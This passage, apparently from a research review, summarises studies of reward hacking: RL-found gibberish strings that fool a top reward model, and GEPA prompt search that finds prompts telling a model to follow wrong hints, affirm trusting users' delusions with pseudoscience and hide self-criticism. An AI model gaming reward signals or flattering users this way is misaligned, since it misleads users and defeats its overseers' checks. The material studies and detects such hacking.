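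### Gibberish and fluent exploits

Language models provide a clearer case of the search space changing while the optimizer stays much the same. When RL exploits a reward model, the answers usually remain readable, but they may be too long, flatter the user, or sound more persuasive than they should. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that even a careful reader may mistake such an answer for a thorough one.

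They tested whether reward models also give high scores to obviously meaningless text. They used GRPO but no longer confined the search to natural language. The search had access only to the reward models' scores, not to their weights or gradients.

They mainly targeted a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for such models. They tested two versions of the search on 100 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and used GPT-5's answers for comparison.

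| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | — |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second version | 43.78 | 100% |

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. High-scoring strings are rare among gibberish, so finding them takes optimization. Kwa and colleagues had found little to exploit when they searched for high-scoring token strings against an older reward model, but they used a different kind of search, so the different results may be due to the search as much as the reward model.

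Ordinary RL seldom finds these exploits because it starts from a model that writes fluently and can reinforce only what the model samples. If a particular string of 100 tokens would score highly, and the model gives each token a probability of one in 1,000, it would produce the whole string once in 10³⁰⁰ answers. RL could learn such a string gradually only if partly garbled answers already scored better than fluent ones. Short strings are much more likely to be sampled, which may be why a model trained with GRPO did learn to write nonsense when Qiu and colleagues rewarded it for brevity.

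Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier RL method for attacking reward models had to write natural language and found readable exploits. Both that method and the later one, which found gibberish, used RL to search for answers that a reward model overrates, though the earlier one also relied on disagreement with other reward models. The difference in their exploits therefore seems to come from what each search could propose.

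Restricting a search to fluent text removes the gibberish exploits, which a person or a simple fluency check could catch anyway, and leaves the ones that are hardest to notice. Developers who examine only the fluent answers from ordinary training may also overestimate how reliable a reward model is.

### Evolving prompts instead of training weights

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared RL with an evolutionary search over written instructions. Their optimizer, GEPA, changes a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task, and leaves its weights alone. Like AlphaEvolve, it uses a language model to propose changes. It works as follows:

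1. Start with a pool containing one simple prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, favoring those that do best on at least one of a set of validation tasks.
3. Have one model, the executor, attempt ten training tasks with that prompt.
4. Show the prompt, answers and rewards to a second model, the optimizer, which writes a revised prompt.
5. Test the revised prompt on the same ten tasks. If the average reward rises, score it on the validation tasks and add it to the pool.
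6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation reward.

The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the researchers also trained that model with RL for comparison. The optimizer was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. They tested both methods in three environments with a built-in exploit:

- **Hinted MMLU:** The model answers multiple-choice questions, and half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The proxy rewards the hinted answer when there is one and the correct answer otherwise. The hints come in six types, such as a black square next to one option or a user's stated opinion.
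- **Targeted Sycophancy:** A simulated user asks about a delusional idea. Notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or is skeptical of it. The proxy rewards agreement with trusting users and a sensible answer to skeptical ones.
- **Word Chain:** The model has to connect two words through a series of common phrases, then list as many weaknesses in its answer as it can. The model that grades the chain also reads this list, so honest self-criticism can lower the score.

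RL usually reached a higher proxy reward, and in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched it. But RL needed about 20 to 160 times as many answers from the executor, depending on the environment. Each GEPA run had a budget of 1,000 scored answers. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA may also explore less well, because it makes a few large changes to a prompt while RL makes many small changes to the weights.

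Even this small search found prompts that gamed the proxy almost every time. The table shows the highest-scoring prompt in each environment, or the range across the six types of hint. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and the hacking rate includes only tasks where the exploit was possible.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
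| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These are the best prompts from many runs, so they show what GEPA can find rather than what it typically finds. The paper's main comparison measures how visible the hacking is in models grouped by how often they hack, so it doesn't establish whether GEPA games a proxy less than RL does at the same reward.

#### When the proposing model is reluctant

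All the prompts in the table came from runs in which the researchers asked the optimizer to look for exploits. Without that request, the optimizer models seemed less likely to suggest any, which Biddulph and Carroll think is probably because of the models' alignment training. The researchers made the request in an added paragraph, where they told the optimizer to include whatever strategies earned the most reward and explained that the purpose was to find flaws in a simulated environment.

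Reluctance mattered less in Hinted MMLU, where GEPA usually found the exploit quickly with or without the request. In each of the other two environments, only one of the nine runs without the request produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60 percent. The request raised the final proxy reward by 0.06 in Hinted MMLU and by similar amounts in the others, but only the increase in Hinted MMLU was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

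Some runs may have missed the exploit because the optimizer didn't notice it. To try to remedy poor exploration, Biddulph and Carroll also showed the optimizer high-scoring answers from an RL-trained model. In Word Chain, this raised the final reward by a further 0.18, the largest effect of any change they tried. Discovering the exploit in that environment seems to have been at least as hard as getting the optimizer to use it.

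Random mutation and the noise that ES adds to weights don't avoid exploits in this way. When a language model writes the proposals, its training partly determines the base distribution and can make some exploits rare before any selection takes place. But this protection is weak, because one added paragraph can remove much of it.

#### Reading and deleting the exploits

The prompts that caused frequent hacking usually stated the exploit explicitly. One told the executor to choose any option marked with a black square, regardless of the facts. The best Word Chain prompt told it to call every connection valid and never express doubt. The prompt for Targeted Sycophancy described how to recognize a trusting user, then told the executor to confirm that user's beliefs and cite scientific-sounding support.

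Biddulph and Carroll had a language model check whether each prompt described the exploit or, for RL-trained models, whether their written reasoning did. In Word Chain, among models with hacking rates above 60 percent, it found a description in 93 percent of hacking cases when the optimizer had been looking for exploits, 32 percent in the one run where it had not, and 1 percent for RL. The researchers had deliberately chosen exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing, which favors prompts in this comparison. For complicated exploits in code, they expect an RL-trained model's reasoning to be about as revealing as a prompt.

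A readable exploit is also easier to remove. The researchers gave the optimized prompts to another model, described the exploit, and asked it to delete any instructions that encouraged it. In all three environments, this lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward. In Word Chain, where the average run hacked less than the best one, the averages were:

| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
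|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 0.39 | 47% |
| After deletion, with the exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
| After deletion, with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

In Word Chain, the editor needed the specific definition of gaming. With only the general definition, it did not treat an instruction to leave out criticism as gaming, because it had no way to tell that every user had asked for criticism. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. A person could also do the editing, since each run produces one prompt that is short enough to read in full. RL leaves no such text to edit, because what the model has learned is spread across its weights.

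Deletion didn't always remove the whole effect. One edited prompt for Targeted Sycophancy no longer contained an instruction to agree with users, but it still recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", and the executor kept supporting delusions with pseudoscience. In an earlier version of Word Chain, GEPA sometimes wrote prompts that prohibited weak connections but required three-word chains. The executor usually used a weak connection without saying it was weak. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice that such instructions were odd.

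A prompt can also describe an exploit correctly and still fail to make the model use it. One type of hint in Hinted MMLU showed the executor a wrong answer that it had supposedly given earlier, and the proxy rewarded repeating it. But the user's message told the executor not to rely on its previous answer, and the executor often followed the user's message over the system prompt. Removing that instruction from the user's message raised the average reward for one such prompt from 0.69 to 0.87. RL can change how a model responds to conflicting instructions, but a search over prompts has to work with the way the model already responds to them.

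GEPA's exploits are readable because a language model writes the proposals. Biddulph and Carroll point out that methods that build prompts token by token or with gradients can find prompts that work but that nobody can understand.
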